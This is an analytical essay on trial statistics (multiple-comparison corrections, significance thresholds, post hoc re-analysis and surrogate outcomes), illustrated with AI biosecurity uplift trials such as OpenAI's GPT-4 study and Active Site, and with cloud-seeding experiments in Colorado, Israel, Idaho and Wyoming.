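**False discovery rate control**, usually by the Benjamini-Hochberg method, gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the expected share of false positives among reported findings, rather than the chance of any false positive. With five outcomes and a 5% limit, the method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. It finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as findings. The standard version assumes that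 the tests are independent or positively related.

The methods can give very different results on the same data. In this invented example, the second column shows the order in which researchers had chosen to test the outcomes.

| p-value | Planned place | Bonferroni | Holm | Ordered testing | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 2nd | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 0.011 | 4th | Reject | Accept | Not reached | Accept |
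| 0.020 | 1st | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 0.030 | 5th | Reject | Not reached | Not reached | Accept |
| 0.300 | 3rd | Reject | Not reached | Reject | Reject |

Researchers therefore need to choose the method before they see the results. Otherwise the choice of correction becomes one more thing to search over.

A trial that corrects for more tests needs more people to keep the same power. The next table assumes one-sided tests, a Bonferroni correction, and 80% power when the trial runs only one test.

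| Number of tests | Chance of a false positive without correction | p-value required | Sample needed to keep 80% power | Power if the sample stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 1.0 times | 80% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 | 1.6 times | 56% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 | 1.9 times | 46% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.0025 | 2.2 times | 37% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.001 | 2.5 times | 27% |

For ten one-sided tests, z_α in the sample-size formula rises from 1.645 to 2.576 while z_β stays at 0.84, so the sample must be about 1.9 times as large (3.42²/2.49²). For two-sided tests, the factor is 1.7.

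Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when outcomes are closely related. If ten scores measured exactly the same thing, there would be only one test. A randomization test can allow for this. For each imaginary draw, a computer recalculates all ten p-values and records the smallest. Researchers then check how often this value is at least as low as the smallest p-value in the actual study. Because every draw uses the same people's scores, the method accounts for how strongly the scores are correlated.

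### OpenAI's study of 100 people

OpenAI published one of the first uplift trials in January 2024. The trial randomly assigned 50 biology experts and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The participants answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. The researchers compared those with and without GPT-4 on accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how difficult they found the tasks.

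On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised average completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Gupta and colleagues describe the uplift as at most mild and not significant after a Bonferroni correction.

Five measures, five stages and two groups of participants allow 50 comparisons. Correcting for all 50 would require a p-value below 0.001, while correcting only for the ten accuracy scores would require one below 0.005. With about 25 people per arm in each group, a trial using the 0.001 threshold has 80% power only if the model improves scores by about 1.2 standard deviations, enough to lift an average participant above 88% of the control arm.

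Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, objected that this strictness had hidden a real difference. OpenAI acknowledged that if it had tested only total accuracy, the difference would have been significant.

Marcus was right that the trial could not rule out a worrying effect, and all four average differences favored GPT-4. But choosing total accuracy after learning that it would have passed makes its p-value unreliable. Still, accuracy was an obvious candidate for a primary endpoint, so the uncorrected result deserves more weight than the best of 50 arbitrary comparisons would. If OpenAI had named accuracy as the primary endpoint in advance, both sides could have accepted the result. For GPT-4, the question is now only of historical interest because much stronger models have replaced it.

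### Active Site's secondary outcomes

Active Site named a primary endpoint, success at all three core laboratory tasks, and tested it at the full 5% significance level. Hong and colleagues then reported results for the five individual tasks without correcting the p-values for multiple comparisons. The lowest was 0.059, for cell culture. If the five tests were independent and the models made no difference, at least one p-value would be 0.059 or lower about 26% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for the five tests raises 0.059 to 0.295.

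No task was significant in the full analysis, so correcting for multiple tests would not have changed which results were significant. In the analysis limited to people who stuck with the study, cell culture had a p-value of 0.025, which would not have been significant after correction. With five tasks, Bonferroni and Holm both require the smallest p-value to be 0.01 or lower.

It was reasonable not to correct the secondary outcomes for multiple testing, because Hong and colleagues reported all five and readers can make the correction themselves. Ordered testing, which stops at the first outcome that isn't significant, would have been worse. The primary endpoint wasn't significant, so the researchers would have had to stop before testing the secondary outcomes, even if AI had doubled success in cell culture with a p-value of 0.0001. A company that wants early warning of danger shouldn't adopt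 a rule that discards a result like that.

The cell culture result is best treated as a lead to confirm, as FACE-1 should have been. A new trial could make cell culture its only primary endpoint, though it would need at least twice as many people as the first trial.

### Amazon's decision rule

The Amazon-led study had 527 participants in four fields and many more outcomes, so Gupta and colleagues set a rule that combined two comparisons to decide when uplift was "material". "Generative" uplift is the difference between people who planned from scratch with the model and those who did so without it. "Revisionist" uplift is the improvement when people revised their first-day plans with the model.

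A score shows material uplift only if both comparisons are significant after a Bonferroni correction and both show an increase of at least 10% of the score's range. This threshold is one point on a scale from 0 to 10, or ten percentage points on an estimated probability. A field meets the criterion if at least one score qualifies.

For radiological plans, experts rated four stages on five measures each and gave four ratings to the plan as a whole, making 24 scores. Correcting for 24 tests requires a p-value below about 0.002, or 0.001 if both comparisons for each score are counted. Gupta and colleagues don't say how many tests they corrected for. They compared 35 radiological plans written with the model with 85 written without it. With those sample sizes, the smallest true effect they had an 80% chance of detecting is about 0.56 standard deviations for a single test and 0.79 after correcting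 for 24.

Requiring two significant comparisons makes false positives much rarer, but the comparisons aren't independent. The crossover group's first-day plans are part of the control group for generative uplift and the starting point for revisionist uplift. If those people happened to write poor plans on the first day, both comparisons would exaggerate the model's benefit. The rule also makes a real effect easier to miss. If each comparison had 80% power and the two were independent, the chance that both would detect a real effect would be 64%.

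Gupta and colleagues reported material uplift only for radiological plans, but their written results support just half of the criterion. They describe significant generative uplift on technical scores but no matching revisionist uplift. For chemical plans, they describe revisionist uplift on operational scores but no technical uplift, and they concluded that the chemical field did not meet the criterion. If they found only generative uplift for radiological plans, that field should have failed too.

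The average ratings also leave room for doubt. Technical experts gave radiological plans written with the model a 28% likelihood of successful delivery, but gave plans revised with it 17%. For the revised plans' score to meet the rule, the same people's first-day plans must have averaged 7% or less. The result as Gupta and colleagues state it does not follow from their rule. Another of the 24 scores may still have passed both comparisons, and the paper's chart of differences marks which ones were significant.

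Their overall determination also required three other criteria, and the radiological field met all of them. All four fields exceeded the thresholds for two of these, expert-level ratings and technical instruction, so those two did little to distinguish the fields.

Finding generative uplift alone would still have been a good reason to act. Amazon added safeguards and retested the model before wider release. Someone planning an attack needs only one effective way to use a model, and Gupta and colleagues say that writing a plan and revising one are fundamentally different. Agreement between the two comparisons therefore isn't like a successful replication. If both must show uplift, a model that greatly helps people write a plan can pass because it is no better than a search engine at improving one.

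The minimum size can also hide important effects. Technical experts estimated that biological plans written or revised with the model had, on average, a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. If a new model quadrupled that to 10.4%, the increase would be 7.8 percentage points, which is below the minimum. The 0.88-point gain for experts in OpenAI's study would also have fallen just short of Amazon's minimum.

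### How strict the threshold should be

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, alongside estimates of effect size with confidence intervals. The threshold is as strict as a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, but it applies even to a study that runs only one. The guidelines note that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioral sciences hold up when researchers test them with new data. They cite a 2018 proposal by a large group of researchers to call results with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive".

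The case for the stricter threshold is strongest when most tested ideas are wrong. Suppose one idea in eleven is right and studies have 80% power. With a threshold of 0.05, about 38% of significant results will be false. A threshold of 0.005, with samples large enough to keep the same power, reduces that to about 6%. But if half the ideas are right, only about 6% of significant results will be false even at 0.05. A capable AI model could plausibly help novices with a technical task, so the share of right ideas in uplift research is probably closer to half than to one in eleven.

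A stricter threshold also makes a trial more likely to miss real uplift unless researchers recruit more people. Suppose that 30 out of 100 new models give dangerous uplift and the other 70 give none, and that companies test each model in a trial with 80% power at a one-sided threshold of 0.05.

| Threshold | False alarms among 70 safe models | Misses among 30 dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 6 |
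| 0.005 | 0.35 | 16 |

The stricter threshold prevents about three false alarms and adds about ten misses. It is worth using for release decisions only if a false alarm does more than three times as much harm as a miss. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, a miss is probably much worse, since a false alarm means some unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release.

Strict thresholds became popular in fields where researchers want to find an effect, and there they limit wishful thinking. But a company testing its own model may prefer to find no effect, and a strict correction for multiple tests makes that result more likely.

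A company could start more testing and temporary safeguards whenever any serious outcome has an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, or even 0.10. With 20 outcomes and a threshold of 0.10, a harmless model would set off about two false alarms on average, so the follow-up test needs to be quick and cheap enough to run every time. The stricter 0.005 threshold could apply when researchers publish a general claim about how AI affects people's abilities.

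## What re-analysis after the fact can and cannot show

When a trial misses its primary endpoint, or outsiders doubt a reported success, researchers often re-analyze the data. They may find mistakes, or learn that the result depends on a single choice in the analysis. But they can't add storms or people to the sample, and they usually know the original result before they decide what to change. Cloud seeders argued for decades over re-analyses of experiments in Colorado and Israel.

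### Climax and the Colorado pilot project

Art Rangno was a forecaster on a large seeding project in Colorado in the 1970s and became a leading critic of the experiments that had inspired it. As he recounts in *Cloud Seeding History*, scientists at Colorado State University ran a randomized experiment on winter storms near Climax, Colorado, for four and a half seasons. They reported that seeding had increased snowfall by 50% to 100% on days when the air at the 500 hPa level, roughly five and a half kilometers up, was warmer than about −20 °C. A follow-up experiment, Climax II, gave similar results by 1970. So did one at Wolf Creek Pass, where the scientists randomized whole winters instead of days.

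The experimenters also had a physical explanation. In 1968 they reported that clouds with tops warmer than −20 °C had too few natural particles on which ice could form. Such clouds would produce little snow by themselves, and silver iodide would help them most. The experimenters used the temperature at the 500 hPa level as the cloud-top temperature because they believed that the tops usually lay near that level. The snowfall records seemed to fit the explanation. As the temperature rose above −20 °C, snowfall dropped sharply on unseeded days, but snowfall on seeded days kept rising.

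This agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because the estimated gain and the support for the explanation came from the same comparison. If the seeded group had the heavier warm storms by chance, seeding would appear to work on warm days. The lighter storms left in the unseeded group would also make warm clouds look short of ice.

In 1973 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded from Climax that "precipitation can be substantially increased and on a determinate basis". The US Bureau of Reclamation was already testing the idea on a larger scale in its Colorado River Basin Pilot Project, which ran from 1970 to 1975. The project covered more than 1,200 square miles of the San Juan Mountains and used up to 87 recording gauges. The contractor who measured the snow did not know which days had been seeded. The project did not show a significant increase.

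In November 1975 a newspaper reported that one of the project's meteorologists planned to re-analyze the Colorado State experiments, and the experimenters then reviewed their own work. By 1977 they acknowledged that in both Climax experiments, naturally heavier storms had by chance fallen on the seeded warm days. They withdrew the results at a conference in 1979, where Rangno showed that the same kind of chance imbalance had occurred at Wolf Creek Pass.

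Dividing the days by temperature made such luck more likely. If a quarter of the days are warm, the standard error for those days alone is about twice that for all days. Randomizing by winter leaves even fewer units. There are only 20 ways to choose which three of six winters to seed, so even the most favorable result has a one-sided p-value of 0.05.

Defenders of Climax argued that the pilot project had been an unfair test because its staff had to forecast suitable clouds 24 hours ahead. Nobody could do that reliably, so the staff could not easily avoid seeding unsuitable clouds, which would have diluted any effect. When defenders later sorted the project's days by cloud-top temperature, the results supported Climax. But they were again relying on a small group of days that they had picked when they already had the results. The experimenters, including Lewis Grant and the statistician Paul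 Mielke, also re-analyzed the Climax data in the following years to restore their result, and critics challenged them.

Rangno and Hobbs (1993), in *Further Analyses of the Climax Cloud-Seeding Experiments*, found that the result depended on the control stations, which the experimenters had chosen halfway through Climax I. Seeding had no apparent effect after that point. Choosing controls after seeing some of the data can produce this pattern even if seeding does nothing. Suppose researchers choose among 20 stations after seeing half the data, and chance makes the estimated gain vary from station to station with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the most favorable station will show a gain of about 19% in the first half and none in the second. Real stations are not independent of each other, so the false gain would be smaller. Half an experiment is also a weak test,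 but a gain that stops when researchers fix their controls is a warning sign that the choice of controls produced it.

Rangno and Hobbs also found that the experimenters' method of assigning temperatures to days favored widespread storms with tops far above the 500 hPa level. In those storms, the temperature at that level was not the cloud-top temperature. They calculated that silver iodide released from the ground was unlikely to have affected snow at Climax in southwesterly winds, the category with the largest reported gain.

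The retraction of Climax II was based on faulty data. By Rangno's account, critics discovered in the 1980s that the experimenters had assigned some snowfall to the wrong days, mostly in favor of seeding. After the critics corrected these errors, Climax II showed neither a gain from seeding nor the lucky draw that the experimenters had used to explain the apparent gain.

New measurements did more than re-analysis to settle the physical question. Late in the pilot project, aircraft from the University of Washington and the University of Wyoming measured far more natural ice in clouds with warm tops than the 1968 report had described. Those clouds already had so much ice that silver iodide could add little. Rangno later spent 30 years in the Washington group and is not a neutral historian, so the Wyoming flights are the more independent check. The experimenters' own retraction is also strong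 evidence, because they had strong reasons to avoid it.

### Israel's other target area

For a time, Israel seemed to have the strongest evidence anywhere for cloud seeding. Israel 1 covered 364 days between 1961 and 1967. Each day, the experimenters chose at random whether aircraft would seed the north or the center of the country, with a buffer zone between them. Benjamini and colleagues put the combined rainfall gain at 15% (p = 0.009). Israel 2 covered 388 days between 1969 and 1975, and the experimenters reported a 13% gain in the north compared with rain on the nearby coast (p = 0.028). Israel began routine seeding in the north in 1975. Israel 3 tested seeding in the south from 1975 to 1995 and found no benefit.

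Israel 2 also had a southern target, which aircraft seeded on days when they did not seed the north. Early analyses covered only the north. Gabriel and Rosenfeld (1990), in *The second Israeli rainfall stimulation experiment*, analyzed both areas and found an apparent increase in rainfall in the north and an equally strong apparent decrease in the south. They could not tell whether seeding had opposite effects in the two areas, whether only the southern decrease was due to chance, or whether both results were.

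A lucky draw would produce the same pattern. Suppose seeding does nothing, but the days on which aircraft seeded the north happened to be 15% wetter across the whole country. The north then gets 1.15 times as much rain on its seeded days as on its unseeded days. The south's seeded days are the drier ones, so its ratio is 1/1.15, or 0.87. The root double ratio, which combines both areas, is √(1.15 × 0.87), or 1.00. The crossover design protected the experiment against this accident only if researchers analyzed both areas.

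The original crossover analysis of Israel 2 gave a null result. In *A New Look at the Israeli Cloud Seeding Experiments*, Rangno and Hobbs (1995) argued that the northern target looked wet because of the control stations it was compared with. On the days when aircraft seeded the north, rain was naturally heavier over most of Israel, Lebanon and Jordan, but the coastal control stations were in a small area that missed much of this extra rain. The experimenters had selected those stations after the experiment began. Rangno and Hobbs also thought Israel 1 was a false positive, partly because rain had apparently increased in the buffer zone and in neighboring countries.

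*Reassessment of rain enhancement experiments and operations in Israel including synoptic considerations* (Levin, Halfon and Alpert, 2010) reanalyzed the daily rain gauge records and estimated a 12% gain for Israel 2 in the north, so the original arithmetic was sound. It then made the same calculation for central Israel, about 100 km to the south. The table below gives rainfall on days when aircraft seeded the north, divided by rainfall on days when they did not, for gauges that met a minimum standard of precision.

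| Region | Inland | Coast | Double ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, the seeded target | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Center, for comparison | 1.30 | 1.13 | 1.15 |

The center had an apparent gain at least as large as the north's, although nobody was seeding it on those days. This strongly suggests that the weather, not silver iodide, carried more rain inland. But the comparison is weakened by a fact reported in a footnote to the paper: aircraft seeded off the center's coast on the other days. If that seeding reduced inland rain, it would also have raised the center's double ratio. Levin and colleagues cite earlier work that found seeding there ineffective, but Gabriel and Rosenfeld could not rule out a real loss of rain in the south.

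Levin and colleagues also found that deep low-pressure systems, whose strong winds carry rain from the coast into the hills, were present on 41% of seeded days in Israel 2 and 28% of unseeded days. These lows brought 50% of the rain on seeded days and 37% on unseeded days. For this difference alone to create a 12% gain, the ratio of inland to coastal rain would have to be more than twice as high in deep lows as in other weather. That seems too large to be plausible, so deep lows probably explain only part of the gain.

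When Levin and colleagues extended the analysis to the years from 1949 to 2007, the double ratio was exactly 1.00. The many additional days made the estimate more precise, but the comparison was less fair because nobody randomized the seeding after 1975. Operators seeded mostly on days with heavier rain, and many of the unseeded days came from years before seeding began.

Amir Givati and Daniel Rosenfeld, who defended seeding, argued that air pollution from the coast had been reducing rain in the hills and that seeding had offset the loss. If so, comparing recent seeded days with cleaner decades would hide a real benefit. Alpert and colleagues (2008) tested the pollution argument using the same stations and a few more. The answer depended on the choice of control stations, as it had at Climax. Levin and colleagues report that rain in the hills had fallen relative to coastal stations downwind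 of the shore, but not relative to stations farther upwind. Rain had increased at the downwind stations, probably because cities had grown.

Defenders also stressed how statistically significant Israel 1's result had been. Levin and his colleagues replied that Israel 2 was supposed to confirm that result with the same crossover design and had failed. The critics' argument is stronger, because a low p-value in the first experiment doesn't make up for a failed replication. Israel 1 also had irregularities. In *Comments on the special issue of Communications in Statistics*, Neyman (1979) pointed out that its experimental unit began as a week, became a day starting at 8 p.m., and then became a day starting at 8 a.m. The changes may have been made for practical reasons. Neyman's description of the design as unprecedented drew two published protests.

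| Data | Comparison | Estimated change in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Israel 1 | Both areas, crossover | +15% |
| Israel 2 | North against the coast | +13% |
| Israel 2 | Both areas, crossover | About zero |
| Israel 3 | South | No gain found |
| Routine seeding to 1990 | North against the coast, historical model | +6% to +11% |
| 1949 to 2007 | North against the coast, all years | Zero |

The estimate for routine seeding comes from *Estimation of the effect of operational seeding on rain amounts in Israel* (Nirel and Rosenfeld, 1995), which predicted target-area rain from its historical relation to control-area rain.

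The Water Authority stopped seeding after a new trial, Israel 4, found almost no gain in rainfall. But the trial's confidence interval reached +16%, so it could not show that the earlier gains of 13% and 15% were false. Further analysis of rain from the 1960s is unlikely to show that either.

### Active Site's pooled model

The Active Site trial also missed its primary endpoint, because only nine of its 153 participants completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues responded with a Bayesian analysis of everyone's success or failure at all five tasks, which gave them 765 results. In simplified form, their model is

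log odds of success = ease of the task + effect of AI on that task + skill of the participant.

The model assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks vary around a common average. It estimates the effect on each task by combining that task's own results with the common average, a method called partial pooling. In a simple version, the weight on the task's own results is τ²/(τ² + s²), where τ is how much the true effects vary between tasks and s is the task's standard error. If τ is 0.3, this weight is one half for a task with a standard error of 0.3 and one tenth for a task with a standard error of 0.9.

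For a hypothetical new task of the same kind, Hong and colleagues estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps. For the three core tasks together, their model's estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), while the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model also uses results from the individual tasks, and the AI arm did better on four of the five.

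Using that information is reasonable, since nine successes provide very little evidence. But the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that AI's effect on one task is informative about its effect on another. The trial's transcripts give some reason to doubt this, because participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often got incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. Five tasks are also too few to measure how much the effects vary, so the prior may noticeably influence the estimate.

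The risk ratio of 1.42 applies to one task, not to the whole sequence. If three independent tasks each had a risk ratio of 1.42, the ratio for completing all three would be 2.9. The ratio also depends on how difficult the new task is. If AI multiplies the odds of success by 1.6, the risk ratio is 1.09 for a task that 78% of people can do without AI and about 1.5 for one that 7% can do. By coincidence, the interval for the primary endpoint also ends at 2.62, which makes the two results easier to confuse.

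Hong and colleagues compared four models and chose the one that best predicted results left out of the fitting. The other three gave similar pooled estimates, although they differed on individual tasks. Choosing a model this way is much better than choosing control stations halfway through an experiment. But all four models used outcomes from the same five tasks, so their agreement doesn't test whether those tasks should be pooled.

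Hong and colleagues also looked for subgroups, as the Climax experimenters had, but they planned most of these checks before learning who was in which arm. They found no evidence that reasoning ability, biology experience or earlier use of AI changed the benefit in cell culture (p-values ranged from 0.12 to 0.90). A trial of this size could easily miss such differences, and they based no claims on these checks.

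### How far participants got

Hong and colleagues also divided every task except pipetting into smaller steps and recorded the last step each person completed. For each task, they fitted an ordinal regression, which estimates how much AI multiplies the odds of getting past any given step. The probability that AI helped ranged from 80.9% to 96.4% across the four tasks.

The extra detail helps because it distinguishes someone who fails at the last step from someone who never started. But the model assumes that AI multiplies the odds by the same amount at every step. In molecular cloning, the AI arm was ahead at every step except the last, where it fell behind. A single odds ratio averages over that reversal, even though only the last step produces a finished result.

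The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, but these leads are not independent evidence. Anyone who reaches the fifth step must have completed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry forward, and the same people appear in all four tasks. With a weak prior, a 96.4% probability of benefit corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.04, and 80.9% to about 0.19. None of these results would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests.

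Neither model can replace the failed primary test. The researchers turned to the pooled model after seeing how few people had succeeded, and it estimates a different quantity and requires extra assumptions. Even if those assumptions hold, the model gives about a one in seven chance that AI doesn't help with a typical task. A company should still use the estimate when deciding on safeguards, because a modest benefit is a better guess than no benefit.

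### Recoding one step of the trial

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and at RAND published a re-analysis based on the AI arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They wanted to know why AI had not helped more with molecular cloning. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer.

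In the original coding, 60 people in the AI arm requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most people failed because they lacked laboratory skill. But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues recorded what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used the wrong pieces and another four had used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the laboratory step was 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

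The recoding corrects a real weakness in the original measure, and it makes bad advice from the models a more likely cause of failure. But 41% is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge with the phrase "could be as high as." People who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Coding only the last attempt adds another bias. If someone used the right pieces, made a mistake at the bench, and then switched to the wrong ones, the recoding would count that person as having chosen badly. With only 29 people, the 95% interval is also wide, from about 26% to 59%.

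A bigger problem is that the recoding covers only the AI arm. In the internet arm, 14 people succeeded at cloning. If 29 people in that arm also made the right choices, the models were no worse than a search engine at this step. If 45 did, the models misled people, but the AI arm did better in the laboratory, where 41% of those who made the right choices succeeded, against 31% in the internet arm. These possibilities have very different implications for uplift, and telling them apart requires recoding the internet arm in the same way.

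Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models give more accurate advice and handle poorly written prompts much better. They suggest that future trials could therefore find more uplift. This is plausible, especially for steps that people can complete on a computer, but better advice doesn't guarantee that more novices will succeed.

### What makes a re-analysis credible

Outsiders need the raw data because some errors don't show up in a published summary. The errors at Climax included snowfall assigned to the wrong day, and the Active Site trial used a loose definition of a correct request. Neyman wanted at least two research groups with different outlooks to re-evaluate as many completed seeding experiments as possible. The groups would have unlimited access to the same data and funding from outside the agencies that funded cloud seeding. He expected the work to take several years. Active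 Site has published the code for both its planned and its post hoc analyses, which makes independent checks much quicker.

Researchers should also show the result of every reasonable analysis, including the figures that go into a ratio. Neyman gives an example from Tasmania, where seeded periods had 8% less rain than unseeded ones in the target area and 21% less in the northern control area. With that control, the double ratio is 0.92/0.79, or 1.16, which looks like a 16% gain even though the target area got less rain when seeded. For Active Site, it would be useful to leave out one task at a time and see how much the 1.42 changes.

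The randomization test for multiple outcomes can also account for a search through analyses if researchers redo every choice they made, such as which control stations to use, on each shuffled dataset. To do this, they need to write down how they made those choices.

When a re-analysis depends on human judgment, as recoding notebooks does, coders should apply the same rules to both arms without knowing which arm a notebook came from. Someone else would need to remove references to AI from the notebooks first. The coders should also not know who eventually succeeded, because they may be tempted to find an early mistake in the notebook of someone who failed. Two people should code each notebook independently and report how often they disagree.

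Finally, a re-analysis should produce a prediction that new data could contradict. The SecureBio and RAND figures allow a rough one. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded in the laboratory, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI arm (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% in the internet arm. The risk ratio would be about 1.75. A new trial would need about 120 people per arm to detect that difference with 80% power, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

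Researchers could test part of this prediction much sooner. Choosing the pieces requires only a computer, so they could randomly assign novices to do it with a 2026 model or with the internet alone, and have results within days. If the novices with the model chose no better than those without it, bad advice in 2025 would be a poor reason to expect more uplift now.

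## When intermediate steps improve but the final outcome does not

A test of how well novices choose pieces of DNA would be quick, but it would measure only one early step. Novices who choose better may still finish no more laboratory work. Researchers call an intermediate measure a surrogate outcome when they use it in place of the result they care about. Surrogates are attractive because they usually cost less, give results sooner and are less noisy.

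In a well-known medical trial, drugs that improved a surrogate measure increased deaths. People with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. Results published in 1991 showed that 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

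### How gains multiply, and how they disappear

Suppose a task has four steps. Without AI, half the people who reach each step complete it, so 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, finish the task. With AI, 65% of those who reach each step complete it, so 0.65⁴, or 17.9%, finish. A modest 1.3-fold gain at each step therefore multiplies the overall completion rate by 1.3⁴, or about 2.9.

We now add a fifth step that only 5% of people complete, with or without AI. The last column gives the sample size needed for 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% significance level.

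| | Finish without AI | Finish with AI | Ratio | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 | 94 |
| Five steps | 0.31% | 0.89% | 2.9 | 2,200 |

The ratio is the same, but very few people in either arm would finish. With 77 people per arm, about the size of the Active Site trial, researchers would see no finishers in either arm 39% of the time. The uplift would still exist, and the 2.9-fold gain would become visible if a better tool or a skilled partner later removed the bottleneck.

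In other cases the gain really does disappear. The calculation above assumes that people who need AI to pass the early steps do as well later on as people who would have passed without it. Suppose instead that the last step requires a manual skill that only 20 of the 100 people in each arm have, and that half of those 20 complete it. All 20 pass the first step with or without AI, but the total number who pass it rises from 40 without AI to 70 with it. Ten people finish in each arm, so a 75% gain at the first step leads to no gain at the end.

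Researchers can look for this pattern by comparing success rates among participants who reach the last step. Here, 10 of 40 succeed without AI (25%) and 10 of 70 succeed with it (14%). In the five-step example, the two rates would be equal. This comparison is only descriptive, because access to AI changed who reached the last step.

### Seeded lines over Idaho

For a long time, cloud seeders couldn't show that seeding increased snowfall over a winter, and they had never observed silver iodide turn a mountain cloud into snow on the ground. *Precipitation formation from orographic cloud seeding* (French, Friedrich and colleagues, 2018) divides the problem into three successive stages: establishing the physical chain of events, finding out how often the right conditions occur, and measuring the extra snow over several storms or a season. The paper's own experiment, SNOWIE, addressed the first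 stage.

From January to March 2017, an aircraft flew back and forth across the wind over the Payette Mountains of Idaho, releasing silver iodide from flares. Some flares burned on the aircraft and left a continuous trail, and the crew dropped others about every 30 seconds, or every 3 km. Two mountaintop radars and a research aircraft observed the clouds downwind, and the research aircraft also sampled them before seeding began.

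The best clouds for the experiment contained supercooled droplets and almost no ice, so they gave weak radar echoes. After seeding, bright lines appeared downwind in a zigzag that matched the aircraft's track. Where the crew had only dropped flares, the radar showed separate spots about 3 km apart. Natural snow would be very unlikely to form such a pattern, and ice created by the aircraft itself would have made a continuous line. The researchers therefore didn't need a control group to attribute this snow to seeding. French and colleagues called the observations unambiguous, but added that the data did not by themselves show how effective seeding is.

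*Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding* (Friedrich, Ikeda and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much snow fell in three of the SNOWIE cases. The average depths in the table are the paper's totals divided by the area.

| Date in 2017 | Minutes of seeding | Water | Area | Average depth of water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 19 | 20 | 123,000 m³ | 2,327 km² | 0.05 mm |
| January 20 | 86 | 241,000 m³ | 1,838 km² | 0.13 mm |
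| January 31 | 24 | 340,000 m³ | 2,410 km² | 0.14 mm |

These are large volumes of water spread very thinly. The totals depend on a formula for converting radar echoes to snowfall, and other plausible formulas typically change them by 20% to 47%. The snow gauges were also working near the limits of what they could measure. On January 31, one gauge recorded 0.25 mm as the seeded lines passed, while a second gauge at the same site showed no noticeable increase. Friedrich and colleagues trusted the first because the radar showed the lines passing overhead. They also acknowledged that the clouds might have produced some snow without seeding. That is least likely for January 20, when the clouds around the seeded lines produced almost none.

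The three cases are also a small and unusual selection. Zaremba, Rauber and colleagues (2024), in *On the Radar Detection of Cloud Seeding Effects in Wintertime Orographic Cloud Systems*, report that SNOWIE seeded clouds during 18 periods and that only three gave a clear radar signal. Natural snow was falling in the other 15. To stand out against it, seeding would have had to strengthen the radar echo by at least 5 decibels, roughly tripling it. Nobody knows whether seeding did nothing in those 15 periods or whether natural snow hid its effect. Multiplying the three measured amounts by the number of storms in a winter would therefore not give a sound estimate.

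Whether the Idaho result is an intermediate step depends on who is paying for the seeding. In *Scientists demonstrate that cloud seeding can generate snowfall*, a news release from the US atmospheric research consortium UCAR, SNOWIE scientist Sarah Tessendorf notes that ski resorts might want more snow on selected days. Water managers want a deeper snowpack over the whole winter. SNOWIE came close to measuring the outcome that matters to a ski resort, but a water manager still needs to know the total for the winter.

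### Six years in Wyoming

The Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Project tried to measure that total. Over six years, researchers released silver iodide from ground generators at two mountain ranges, the Medicine Bow and the Sierra Madre. In each suitable storm, they seeded one range, chosen at random, and used the other as the control. *Evaluation of the Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Project (WWMPP) using two approaches* (Rasmussen et al., 2018) analyzed 118 cases and estimated a 3% gain with a p-value of 0.28, which is compatible with no effect.

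Adding more storms would have improved the precision of the estimate only slowly. If the p-value is one-sided, the standard error was about 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5% gain with 80% power would then take more than 750 cases, or nearly 40 years at the project's pace.

Rasmussen and colleagues therefore added an ensemble of computer simulations, running each storm with and without seeding under many combinations of starting conditions and model physics. Both versions of a simulated storm have the same natural weather, so comparing them removes the variation between storms that had hidden any seeding effect in the gauge data. Seeding increased simulated precipitation by 5% on average, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 3% to 7%. That range is not a confidence interval for the true effect, because every version of the model could mishandle silver iodide in the same way, which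 would bias all the estimates.

The simulations depend on modeling the intermediate steps correctly, and SNOWIE's measurements can help test whether they do, which is how Friedrich and colleagues wanted their results used. Observing the chain of events can therefore help researchers estimate the final outcome, but it can't replace that estimate.

Only about 30% of the annual precipitation in these ranges comes from clouds suitable for seeding, so a 5% gain in those clouds adds 1.5% to the year's total. The 3% gain from the randomized comparison adds about 1%.

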